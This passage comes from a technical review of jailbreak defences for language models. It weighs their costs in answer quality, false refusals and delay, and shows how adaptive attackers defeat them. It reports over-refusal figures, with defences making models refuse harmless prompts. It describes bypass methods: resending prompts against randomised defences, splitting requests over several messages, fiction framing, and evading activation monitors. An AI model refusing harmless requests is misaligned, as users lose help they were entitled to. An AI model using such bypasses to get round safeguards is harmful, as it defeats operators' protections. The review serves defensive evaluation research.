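- Output formats: a program that expects only structured data can fail if a defence adds a safety remark before it. A second model that rewrites the answer could also drop a bracket or rename a field.
- Other languages: a paraphraser might answer in English or lose a polite form. In Chinese, where a single character can be a whole word, changing 5% of the characters damages more of the meaning than it would in English.

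Few papers measure these effects, because most report one quality score for all tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score by 14% on MT-Bench but by only 4% (from 4.34 to 4.19) on Just-Eval, a set of 800 varied instructions. The drops for Llama 2 were almost the same. Four of MT-Bench's eight categories are reasoning, maths, coding and extracting information from a text, where exact wording often matters. This may explain the larger drop, but the two tests also differ in scale and grading criteria.

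An operator can check this with little effort by running the defence on its own users' prompts and scoring code, calculations and formatted output separately. A general quality score could miss a defence that completely breaks one task but leaves ordinary conversation intact.

### Contradictory decisions across paraphrases

Rewording a harmless prompt can also change whether the model refuses it. Under a paraphrasing defence, the model responds to wording the user never sees, and it may refuse the paraphrase of a prompt it would have accepted as written. It may also accept the paraphrase of a harmless prompt it would have refused, so the total number of refusals could stay the same while different users get refused.

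Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether models refuse consistently when a prompt is reworded. They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, generated five paraphrases of each, and filtered the results by similarity of meaning, difference in wording and estimated risk, which left about 10,000 prompts. They sent these to nine models with a fixed safety instruction and used keywords to label each answer as a refusal or an acceptance.

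For each refused prompt r, they found the five most similar accepted prompts and averaged a confusion score over the pairs:

score = 0.4 × difference in token embeddings + 0.1 × difference in token probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity

The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts whose average score is at least 0.75. Although Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, the confusion rate was 40.88% for Mistral and 0.40% for Qwen. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals are far less consistent.

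The hundredfold difference in rates comes from a modest difference in average scores, which were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. Each model's scores varied little around its average, and the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average but well above Qwen's. The scores also come from each model's own embeddings and probabilities, which may not be comparable between models.

A deeper problem is that the score rises as the accepted and refused prompts become more different. The most obvious kind of contradiction is accepting one prompt and refusing an almost identical one, but the score will tend to be low in that case because the differences in embeddings and perplexity are small. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model accepts some versions and refuses others.

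Anonto and colleagues suggest their method as a way to evaluate jailbreak defences and cite SmoothLLM, self-reminders and backtranslation, but they did not test any of them. Their fixed safety instruction resembles a self-reminder, but they did not run the models without it, so its effect is unknown. Finding out whether a defence makes refusals more or less consistent would require running the same groups of paraphrases with and without it. A vote over several rewordings might remove some contradictions, while a single paraphrase could add new ones.

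## What the defences cost in quality, refusals and time

Most of the figures so far on the defences' downsides come from papers that introduce a defence, and their authors chose the tasks and settings. Two broader comparisons, from 2025 and 2026, put several defences through the same tests. Their results for SmoothLLM seem to conflict, with almost no downside by one measure in the first and a large downside in the second.

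### Seven defences on seven models

Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, built a three-part benchmark, USEBench. The first part contains 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The model has to discuss the options and give its answer in a set format, and any other format counts as wrong. The second part contains 3,000 jailbreak prompts, made with six attack methods. The third contains 500 prompts that sound alarming, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The dataset they came from labels half of them harmless and half controversial, so it may be reasonable to refuse some of the controversial ones.

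A language model judged the answers in the second and third parts. An answer that contained a refusal followed by the requested help counted as a successful attack in the second part and as a false refusal in the third.

The defences were a perplexity filter, two retraining methods and four methods that change the prompt. The table covers those four. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and the second is the false refusal rate on the alarming prompts, both in per cent.

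| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-reminder | PAT | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 18 / 7 | 18 / 10 | 16 / 22 | 18 / 10 | 11 / 12 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54 / 5 | 54 / 8 | 52 / 10 | 55 / 13 | 58 / 11 |
| Vicuna 7B | 48 / 11 | 47 / 29 | 48 / 38 | 50 / 35 | 48 / 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31 / 46 | 31 / 60 | 30 / 76 | 2 / 47 | 3 / 91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 64 / 76 | 58 / 58 | 64 / 75 |
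| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 / 8 | 65 / 15 | 66 / 38 | 46 / 39 | 58 / 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77 / 9 | 77 / 12 | 82 / 22 | 80 / 6 | 82 / 13 |

Self-reminders raised GPT-3.5's false refusal rate from 8% to 38%. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this, because accuracy rose slightly, from 65% to 66%. SmoothLLM never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point, but it increased false refusals on every model. The perplexity filter changed neither measure, but it also stopped no attacks, because the jailbreak prompts were readable.

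The largest losses were on Llama 2, where ICD cut accuracy from 31% to 3% and PAT cut it to 2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have refused or answered in the wrong format. When Mai and colleagues read Llama 2's replies to the alarming prompts, they found that it often refused ICD's own example instead of the user's request. They had joined the example directly to the user's prompt, so the model may have been unable to tell which request to answer. The same confusion could explain the fall in accuracy, although they report refusals of the example only for the alarming prompts.

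GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with both ICD and self-reminders. Its reasoning was 34% longer on average with the prompt-changing defences, and Mai and colleagues suggest that this helped it find the right answers. A five-point rise on 570 questions is only slightly more than chance would usually produce, but accuracy also rose with PAT.

Some changes in accuracy reflect formatting more than knowledge. Mistral v0.2 scored only 18% without a defence because it often failed to follow the required format. One retraining method raised its score to 50%, mainly by making it follow the format.

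### Combining the three measures

To compare defences with a single number, Mai and colleagues average each measure over the models and calculate

USEIndex = ∛[accuracy × (1 − ASR) × (1 − false refusal rate)]

The result lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. With no defence, it is roughly ∛(0.51 × 0.59 × 0.85), or 0.63. The averages in the table below come from the paper's detailed results and weight every model and attack equally. The last column is the published index.

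| Defence | Accuracy | ASR | False refusals | USEIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 41% | 15% | 0.63 |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 33% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Self-reminder | 51% | 25% | 40% | 0.61 |
| PAT | 44% | 34% | 30% | 0.59 |
| ICD | 46% | 28% | 38% | 0.59 |

(The paper's text gives SmoothLLM's average reduction in ASR as 13 points and ICD's as 8. Its detailed results show the opposite, so the text seems to have swapped them.)

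By this measure, none of the four is clearly better than no defence. But the averages combine models that differ widely in how vulnerable they are without a defence, so the overall score of 0.61 for self-reminders is a poor guide to their effect on GPT-4 or Llama 3. When the same formula is applied to each model separately, self-reminders raise GPT-4's score from 0.77 to 0.83, because average ASR falls from 34% to 11%. They lower Llama 3's score from 0.81 to 0.53. Only 2% of the attacks worked on Llama 3 without a defence, so the reminder had little to prevent and mostly added refusals.

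The formula also weights the three measures equally. The operator of a cooking chatbot would probably care more about false refusals, while the operator of a chemistry chatbot might accept many of them to prevent one harmful answer.

### Quality and over-refusal on two newer models

Mia and colleagues measured utility, over-refusal and response time in the same agent they used for their jailbreak tests. Utility is the average of GPT-5-mini's grades for the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The over-refusal rate includes partial refusals. Response time is the total for one response, including about nine seconds for a separate model to select tools.

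| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B: utility | Qwen3.5-4B: over-refusal | Qwen3.5-4B: seconds | Llama 3.1 8B: utility | Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | Llama 3.1 8B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 2.4% | 72 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 14 |
| Self-reminder | 81.6% | 4.8% | 67 | 75.3% | 22.0% | 15 |
| Intention analysis | 75.2% | 23.2% | 165 | 69.2% | 32.4% | 16 |
| Self-evaluation | 73.1% | 4.4% | 73 | 77.5% | 5.2% | 14 |
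| ICD | 72.9% | 7.6% | 79 | 76.5% | 7.2% | 13 |
| Goal prioritisation | 69.6% | 7.2% | 71 | 63.2% | 17.6% | 14 |
| RPO | 64.3% | 16.0% | 194 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 150 |
| SmoothLLM | 60.1% | 10.0% | 825 | 66.6% | 10.0% | 59 |
| Aligner | 60.0% | 6.8% | 143 | 44.8% | 16.4% | 93 |
| SafeDecoding | 57.1% | 15.6% | 32 | 75.2% | 6.4% | 15 |
| JBShield | 56.2% | 39.6% | 53 | 32.2% | 87.6% | 11 |
| Paraphrasing | 48.3% | 18.8% | 131 | 47.0% | 33.2% | 41 |

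On Llama, none of the defences in the table both stopped most jailbreaks and kept over-refusal low. The seven that cut average jailbreak success to 10% or less refused between 16% and 88% of harmless prompts. The four that refused 10% or fewer still let through 18% to 20% of jailbreaks, compared with 34% for the undefended model. At the extreme, JBShield stopped over 96% of jailbreaks but refused seven out of eight harmless prompts. SafeProbing, another defence in the study, checks for signs of harm during generation. It let through only 5% of jailbreaks and refused 6.4% of harmless prompts.

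Refusals account for only part of the lost utility. A refusal can lose at most the full mark for a prompt, so SmoothLLM's 10% over-refusal rate on Qwen can account for at most 10 of the 16 points it lost. The rest must come from worse answers. This effect is clearer with paraphrasing, which lowered Qwen's relevance grade only from 96% to 88% but its quality grade from 67% to 29%. The answers mostly stayed on the subject, but they were probably less clear or complete, or addressed a slightly different question.

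Aligner, which is meant to improve answers, also made them much worse. On Llama, it cut utility by 31 points but raised over-refusal by only 8, so the reviser may have replaced good answers with weaker ones.

Self-reminders raised Qwen's quality and helpfulness grades by 7 to 8 points each. XSTest's prompts sound dangerous, so the reminder may have led Qwen to explain the safe meaning of a question more carefully, which would not necessarily help with ordinary tasks. On Llama, self-reminders increased refusals from 20 to 55 out of 250, but utility fell by less than a point. Many of the extra refusals may have been partial and still helpful enough to earn good grades.

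### When SafeDecoding cuts the reasoning short

SafeDecoding lowered Llama's utility by less than a point and slightly reduced over-refusal. On Qwen, it lowered utility from 76.4% to 57.1%. Qwen normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the average length of this reasoning fell from 1,020 tokens to 11. Response time fell from 72 to 32 seconds, probably because the model skipped most of the work rather than doing it more efficiently.

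SafeDecoding may cause this through the two tokens it controls. These would normally belong to the reasoning, but SafeDecoding's expert model was trained on refusals that may contain no reasoning. If the expert makes the opening of a direct answer more likely, the model could skip the reasoning and continue from that opening. Mia and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found only that the reasoning became shorter and the answers became worse under the same defence.

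The expert may also have been poorly suited to Qwen, and extra refusals account for some of the loss. Shorter reasoning does not always lower utility this much. SafeProbing cut Qwen's reasoning to 660 tokens, but utility fell only to 72%.

One useful test would turn off Qwen's reasoning without adding a defence and measure how far utility falls. Another would apply SafeDecoding only after the reasoning ends. If that restored both the reasoning and the quality of the answers, developers could fix the problem by starting the defence later.

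### Where the time goes

Self-reminders, ICD and goal prioritisation, which only add ordinary safety text, kept response times within 10% of the undefended time on both models. Intention analysis more than doubled the time on Qwen but added only two seconds on Llama.

With SmoothLLM, the final response took 815 seconds instead of 63 on Qwen and 50 seconds instead of 4 on Llama, excluding the time spent choosing tools. Both took about 12 to 13 times as long, which would fit ten copies running one after another, plus some overhead. The delay on Qwen may be so long because each copy produces its own reasoning. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

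Aligner instead added a similar amount of time on both models, 71 seconds on Qwen and 80 on Llama. This doubled Qwen's response time but made Llama's almost seven times as long. The percentage increase from a separate reviser therefore depends heavily on how fast the protected model is.

RPO's extra time is harder to explain. RPO only adds a fixed piece of text, yet it took 136 seconds longer on Llama. The recorded tokens rose tenfold on Llama, from 298 to 3,007, but on Qwen they fell while the time rose. The added text may sometimes have led to very long answers, or the timing may have included other work.

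The token counts also have problems. SmoothLLM's totals were only 29% higher than the undefended total on Qwen and 25% higher on Llama. That is far too little for ten copies of each prompt, so the counts probably leave most of the copies out. On Qwen, self-reminders and self-evaluation have identical total and reasoning token counts to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so neither defence's token count is reliable.

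A short response time can also be misleading. Llama responded faster with JBShield than without it because the defended model refused most of the prompts, and refusals take less time to generate than answers.

### Why no defence ranks near the top

Mia and colleagues also combine security, utility and efficiency into an overall score. They rescale each measure so that the worst defence gets 0 and the best gets 1:

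rescaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

On Qwen, the undefended model came third with 84.5 points out of 100, and self-reminders came first with 86.8. On Llama, the undefended model came second with 96.5, behind self-evaluation with 97.1.

These rankings are a poor guide to protection against jailbreaks, because the security part of the score uses XSTest's plainly worded harmful requests, on which the undefended models had little room to improve, and the score excludes the jailbreak tests on Llama.

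The efficiency part of the score also favours shorter reasoning. On Qwen, response time counts for 40% of it, total tokens for 30% and reasoning tokens for 30%. SafeDecoding therefore gains points for the shorter reasoning that may have made its answers worse, and it ties with the undefended model overall.

Rescaling can also make large differences look small when one result is extreme. On Qwen, RPO took almost three times as long as no defence, but it loses only about 15% of the time score relative to no defence because SmoothLLM's 825 seconds stretches the scale. Removing SmoothLLM from the comparison would change every other defence's score.

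Self-reminders' first place on Qwen is especially uncertain because it depends partly on the suspicious token counts and because the lead over the undefended model is only 2.3 points.

### Reconciling the results for SmoothLLM

Mai and colleagues measured an average delay of 0.83 seconds for SmoothLLM, compared with more than twelve minutes on Qwen in the 2026 study. Their version sent the model only two copies of each prompt plus the original, and evaluated all the answers together.

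Mai and colleagues probably preserved accuracy by including the original prompt alongside the damaged copies. They changed up to 10% of the characters and saw almost no loss, even on models that started with much higher accuracy than Llama 2. Robey and colleagues used only damaged copies, and with two copies and swap changes, Llama 2 did only slightly better than guessing on a two-choice test.

Multiple-choice questions may also hide some of the damage. The correct answer is among the options, so a model can often recognise it despite a few wrong characters, and the score depends only on which option it picks. A grader reading an open-ended answer can notice missing details, confusion or a comment about strange spelling.

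Changing characters is more likely to cause a false refusal when a prompt is short and sounds alarming. "How to kill a mosquito" has 22 characters, so changing 10% of them means changing two. If both changes fall in "mosquito", the prompt may no longer make clear what the user wants to kill, and a refusal becomes reasonable. This could explain why, in Mai and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, SmoothLLM raised false refusals from 19% to 36% while accuracy fell by only one point.

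The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Both found that the defences worsened responses to alarming but harmless prompts, and the apparent contradiction comes mainly from comparing multiple-choice accuracy with graded answers. The studies also used different models and judges, so it isn't possible to tell how much each difference contributed.

A third study, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, tested SmoothLLM on Llama 3 8B, swapping 10% of the characters. SmoothLLM needed no extra GPU memory and added only a small delay on fast H800 processors, but it wrongly flagged harmless prompts more often than most of the other methods. The delay therefore depends on the hardware, the number of copies and the length of the answers, but false refusals appeared in all three studies.

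### Ordinary questions and alarming ones

A low refusal rate on standard tests is weak evidence that a defence avoids over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on science questions, maths problems and programming tasks, then on XSTest, with 180 prompts in each test. The models tested were diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of an answer at once over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

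| Model | Defence | Refusals: ordinary tasks | Refusals: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None | 0% | 12.2% |
| LLaDA-8B | Self-reminder | 0.9% | 20.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | RPO | 0.2% | 28.3% |
| Dream-7B | None | 1.1% | 28.3% |
| Dream-7B | Self-reminder | 2.6% | 27.5% |
| Dream-7B | RPO | 5.6% | 58.0% |

With either self-reminders or RPO, LLaDA refused fewer than 1% of the ordinary tasks, but it refused substantially more of XSTest's harmless prompts than it did undefended. A later version of LLaDA gave almost the same results. On Dream-7B, self-reminders did not increase refusals on XSTest, but RPO doubled them and also made the model refuse about 12% of the programming tasks.

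The contrast on LLaDA also appears outside diffusion models. Mai and colleagues found that self-reminders left GPT-3.5's accuracy on knowledge questions almost unchanged but made false refusals nearly five times as common. Safety text seems to have the most effect when a prompt contains words that the model associates with harm.

However, even a rate below 1% can affect many people when it applies to most of a chatbot's traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless messages a day, of which 200 sound alarming. At LLaDA's rates, a self-reminder would cause about 91 extra refusals among the ordinary messages and 17 among the alarming ones. The estimate for ordinary messages is very uncertain because it is based on only five refusals, all of maths problems.

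Hazimeh and colleagues measured only refusals on the ordinary tasks, so they would not have detected a defence that made the model give more wrong answers. Detecting this requires comparing scores with and without the defence.

### The cost of added examples

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, made this comparison for models that read both images and text. (They are a different team from the one behind JBShield.) They study jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples of harmful compliance, and describe the effect as a balance:

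log-odds of harmful behaviour = starting value + evidence from harmful examples − evidence from safe examples

The starting value reflects the model's safety training. Adding safe examples can cancel out the harmful ones, but adding them to every prompt also changes how the model handles harmless requests.

Adding eight benign examples lowered the average score over eight standard benchmarks from 79.1 to 76.8 on Qwen3-VL-30B, from 72.1 to 70.4 on the 8B version and from 59.2 to 56.1 on the 2B version. The benchmarks contained no attacks. On the largest model, the visual maths score fell further, from 79.0 to 75.6. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues attribute the losses to an overloaded context, in which the extra material distracts the model from the task. The scores do not distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so the cause remains uncertain.

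To reduce this drawback, the system uses a separate detector to estimate how risky each prompt is. It leaves low-risk prompts unchanged, adds examples to medium-risk prompts and refuses the riskiest. The table compares this approach with other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using image-based attacks and five added examples.

| Defence | ASR | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 72.1 |
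| ICD | 43.0% | 71.6 |
| Benign examples on every prompt | 38.1% | 70.3 |
| Examples or refusal, depending on risk | 25.6% | 71.5 |

The selective method avoided most of the quality loss and stopped more attacks, but much of the extra safety came from outright refusals. When the researchers removed the refusals and kept only the added examples, the attack success rate was 34.9%, close to the rate from adding examples to every prompt. The detector increased the average response time from 1.34 to 1.52 seconds.

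Applying a defence selectively helps users only if the detector recognises their prompts as harmless. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues trained their detector on harmful requests and ordinary questions about photographs. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. Harmless questions like those in XSTest could be harder for it to recognise because they share words with harmful requests, so people who ask them might still get the added examples or a refusal.

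## How attackers who know the defence get past it

Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) so far come from static attacks, which use prompts that aren't adapted to the defence. A real attacker can send a prompt, see whether the chatbot refuses, and try something else. ASRs are often much higher in tests that allow this, though researchers have tested some kinds of intervention defence far more thoroughly than others.

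### What fixed prompts leave out

An attacker can gain a lot just by choosing the existing attack that works best against a defence. In tests by Mia and colleagues on Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM let through 20% of jailbreaks on average, with every attack method weighted equally, but 60% of those made with CodeChameleon.

Against a defence that makes random changes, an attacker can also send the same prompt again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

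1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attackers can get past SmoothLLM by resending the same prompt, because the defence changes it at random each time. Suppose it makes ten altered copies of a jailbreak, and each has an 80% chance of getting a safe response. The majority vote then stops the attack 99.4% of the time, but an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has a 47% chance of getting through at least once. If each copy has only a 60% chance of getting a safe response, ten attempts give the attacker an 84% chance. An operator could make the same changes whenever it receives the same prompt, but the attacker could get different changes by altering a single character. Limits on repeated requests would probably help more.

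Attackers can also learn from the model's replies, because each one shows whether the last change to the prompt worked. A static test covers only a tiny share of possible prompts, many of them found by searching against an undefended model. Stopping them all is weak evidence that a defence would stop prompts found by searching against the defence itself.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

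Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such searches against 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to estimate which changes to a prompt will help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attack prompts, using scores from earlier attempts.
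- Search-based attacks have a language model produce variations of the most promising prompts.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand. Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The researchers tested only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. The table gives the best result from an automated attack on each defence.

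| Defence | Approach | Attack type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | Prompt injection | 96% |
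| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text | Prompt injection | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs of an agent | Prompt injection | 95% |

The tests used different benchmarks, so these figures do not rank the defences. Fixed attacks were clearly less successful, with ASRs as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on their benchmark and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign.

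Of the 12 defences, only RPO is an intervention defence tested against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% against it, and the gradient-based attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues found that adding RPO or either of the other two prompting defences made no measurable difference to the kinds of attack that worked. One prompt that beat RPO presented the request as material for a spy thriller, a familiar type of jailbreak. RPO's optimised text may make known prompts less effective, but it evidently did not remove this weakness.

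Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of attacks without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it, which suggests how much that knowledge helps. Keeping the defence secret therefore gave some protection, but most attacks still succeeded.

On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. One success among hundreds of people was enough to count, so the result does not show how often a single person would succeed.

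### What this implies for smoothing and decoding

None of the 12 defences votes over altered copies of a prompt, as SmoothLLM does, or changes token probabilities, as SafeDecoding does, so the results do not show that either of these two fails against strong adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues also did not choose the 12 at random, so the share they broke is not an estimate for defences in general.

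The results weaken a common argument for smoothing and decoding defences, which is that their reported ASRs are low. Most of the 12 defences had reported ASRs near zero in their original evaluations, so a similar figure for another defence, measured in a similar way, is not strong evidence that it will withstand adaptive attacks. The prompt that beat RPO was fluent English. SmoothLLM has generally done worse against fluent attacks than against gibberish suffixes, so a search for fluent prompts could plausibly beat SmoothLLM too.

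Lin and colleagues tested several smoothing defences more directly by letting PAIR query the defended model. The table compares these results with those for PAIR prompts generated by attacking the undefended model. For SemanticSmooth and DR-Smoothing, it shows the versions that use a trained network to choose the transformations.

| Defence | Vicuna: fixed | Vicuna: adaptive | Qwen2.5: fixed | Qwen2.5: adaptive | GPT-3.5: fixed | GPT-3.5: adaptive |
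|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 24% | 28% | 34% | 40% |
| SemanticSmooth | 22% | 28% | 14% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| DR-Smoothing | 20% | 22% | 10% | 12% | 12% | 16% |

The increases are small, and SemanticSmooth's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell. An attacker who can see the defence's replies should not do worse than one who can't, so the fall is probably due to chance. It may also mean that PAIR made little use of the extra information.

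The 2024 backtranslation tests gave a very different result. PAIR's ASR against SmoothLLM on a larger version of Vicuna rose from 24% to 98% when PAIR could query the defended model. The two studies differ in model size and possibly in how long PAIR could search, and it is unclear which explains the gap. Since PAIR's strength evidently varies this much between tests, "robust to adaptive PAIR" means little without the details of the search.

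SafeDecoding seems to have had less adaptive testing than SmoothLLM. Its low attack success rates against fixed prompts don't show how it would perform against an attacker who searches for prompts that beat it.

### SmoothLLM's own adaptive test

Robey and colleagues also tried to attack SmoothLLM with a modified version of GCG. GCG needs gradients, but SmoothLLM has no usable gradient because it makes random changes and then takes a yes-or-no vote.

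The researchers first considered averaging the gradients over many damaged copies, but changing characters can change the number of tokens in a copy, so the gradients had different sizes and could not be averaged. They then built a stand-in for the defence that changes whole tokens, which keeps the number of tokens the same. They optimised suffixes against this stand-in and tested them on the real defence with ten copies. The suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this finding.

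The test shows that one attack did not work, but it may have failed for reasons other than the strength of the defence. The stand-in damages only the suffix, while SmoothLLM damages the whole prompt. The stand-in also replaces whole tokens, while SmoothLLM changes characters, which can split one token into several unfamiliar pieces. A suffix that survives the stand-in's changes may therefore not survive SmoothLLM's. It would also help to know how well the suffixes worked against the stand-in, because if they failed there too, the search was too weak to reveal much about either system.

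The test was also limited to suffixes found with gradients. Robey and colleagues prove that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and conclude that GCG cannot attack it directly. Reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers do not need gradients from the defended model, so the proof does not apply to them. Robey and colleagues call for new attacks that use meaning or build randomness into the search.

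The SmoothLLM paper also argues that attacking takes far more queries than defending. GCG normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 queries to answer a prompt. The paper describes this as a difference of five to six orders of magnitude, but four to five is closer, since the ratio is 12,800 when SmoothLLM uses 20 queries and 128,000 when it uses two.

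Randomness can force the attacker to send more queries, because one reply is poor evidence of whether a change to the prompt helped. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker needs about 200 tries of each prompt to tell one that works 10% of the time from one that works 20%. An attacker who accepts less certainty can still make progress with fewer tries, but will misjudge more changes.

However, the comparison leaves out that an attacker may be able to reuse a suffix after finding it once, while the operator has to run extra copies of every prompt, including harmless ones. With ten copies, the extra queries pass 256,000 after about 28,000 prompts, which a popular chatbot could receive in minutes. PAIR also needs far fewer queries than GCG and got past SmoothLLM more often.

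### The Purple Problem

When a defence fails, it can be unclear whether the model broke a rule or the rule was too vague. For instance, people may disagree about whether a general account of how a crime works is harmful. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) removed this uncertainty by forbidding the model to write the word "purple", so that nobody could dispute whether it had broken the rule.

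Forbidding any answer that contains the word "purple" separates the definition of a forbidden answer from its enforcement. The definition is exact, so any answer that contains the word is a failure of enforcement. The researchers used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that might lead a model to use the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and kept 285 for testing. They used three open models with 7 billion parameters each and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model and its defence.

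Without a defence, the models used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to the test questions. Kim and colleagues then trained them to avoid it. With their best training method, none of the models used the word in answer to an ordinary question. But when the researchers added suffixes found with GCG to the questions, the models used it at least 96% of the time.

The next step shows most clearly how a fixed test can mislead. Kim and colleagues trained the models again, this time on questions with ten of these suffixes attached. They then tested ten new suffixes made against the earlier version of the models, and all failed, an ASR of 0%. When they searched for suffixes again, this time against the newly trained models, the ASR was between 91% and 100%.

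They also added three input defences to models that already had the first round of training. The table gives the share of attacks that made each model write "purple". "Llama" is the original Llama model, trained to follow instructions.

| Defence | Llama: fixed | Llama: adaptive | Vicuna: fixed | Vicuna: adaptive | Llama 2: fixed | Llama 2: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0% | 90% | 0% | 63% | 0.4% | 82% |
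| Example refusals | 100% | 100% | 0% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 76% |

Each adaptive attack exploited a different weakness. The paraphraser is a language model, so instructions in the user's prompt can affect what it writes. The perplexity filter scores the prompt as a whole, so ordinary text can hide an unusual part. The example refusals, a form of in-context defence, failed on two models without any change to the attack. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded after a new search with the examples in place.

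The Purple Problem is harder than preventing jailbreaks because a single word counts as a failure, whereas a model that begins to give harmful help may still stop before it provides anything useful. Its attackers also had full access to the models, which users of a closed chatbot do not. But the rule was far simpler than any real safety policy, and the defences did not have to keep the models useful. These methods could not enforce even a very simple rule against a determined attacker, but the results do not show how often they would fail on a modern commercial model.

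An output filter did work perfectly. It searches the finished answer for "purple" and blocks any answer that contains the word, and no change to the prompt can hide the word from it. Harmful answers are much harder to recognise, since no list of forbidden words covers them all.

### What an attacker can choose

Each kind of intervention defence relies on some feature of an attack, and an attacker can often change that feature.

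SmoothLLM relies on attacks failing when a few characters change. A jailbreak that still works in every altered copy also passes the vote, however many copies there are. *Breaking the Assumptions* makes this argument about ordinary-language prompts, whose meaning does not depend on any short string. If a story works just as well with spelling mistakes, the attacker does not need to find a suffix that withstands the changes.

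An attacker can also spread a request over several messages. The same audit tested four-message conversations in which each message might look harmless. Four of the six models had refused all 100 single-message attacks without any defence, but between 5% and 76% of the multi-message attacks on them succeeded. A monitor that read the whole conversation flagged only 12% of the successful attacks on all six models. An intervention that treats each message separately would probably miss many of them too.

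Rewording relies on the paraphrase leaving out whatever made the jailbreak work. This happens with some attacks but not others, so an attacker whose first method fails can switch to another. In tests on models that read images and text, *Blind, Not Weak* found that SemanticSmooth reduced the success rate of CodeAttack from 59% to 2%, because summarising the prompt destroyed the code that carried the request. But the success rate rose from 1% to 10% for a cipher attack and from 34% to 51% for another attack, grid distraction.

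SafeDecoding relies on the model continuing to refuse once it has started. In about 12% of Xu and colleagues' cases, the model refused at first and then complied. Those prompts came from static attacks, which were not aimed at this result. An attacker who judged each attempt by the whole answer, rather than its first words, could search for prompts that produce it more often. This is an inference from how the defence works, and a test could show that such prompts are hard to find. *DoubtProbe* raises a related concern, that defences such as SafeDecoding and RAIN depend on how the protected model behaves while it generates text.

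Steering relies on jailbreaks producing a recognisable pattern in the model's activations. An attacker with the model's weights can search for prompts that produce harmful answers and avoid this pattern. JBShield's own adaptive test used this idea but was probably too weak. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) changes GCG's objective to target the defence and gives the attacker more information, including the concept directions, the thresholds and the data used to set them. It also proposes a replacement that checks activations at several layers and positions in the text, and tests it against an attacker who knows these details. Users of a closed model cannot see its activations, so they would have to develop prompts on a similar open model and hope they also work on the closed one.

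### Higher costs and extra layers

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Many people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably copy a prompt from the internet and give up if it fails, and static tests are a reasonable guide to how well a defence stops them. Making attacks take more computation may also deter more serious attackers. In the Purple Problem, GCG needed 100 steps to find a working suffix for the undefended Llama model, more than 500 after the first round of training, and 2,300 after the second.

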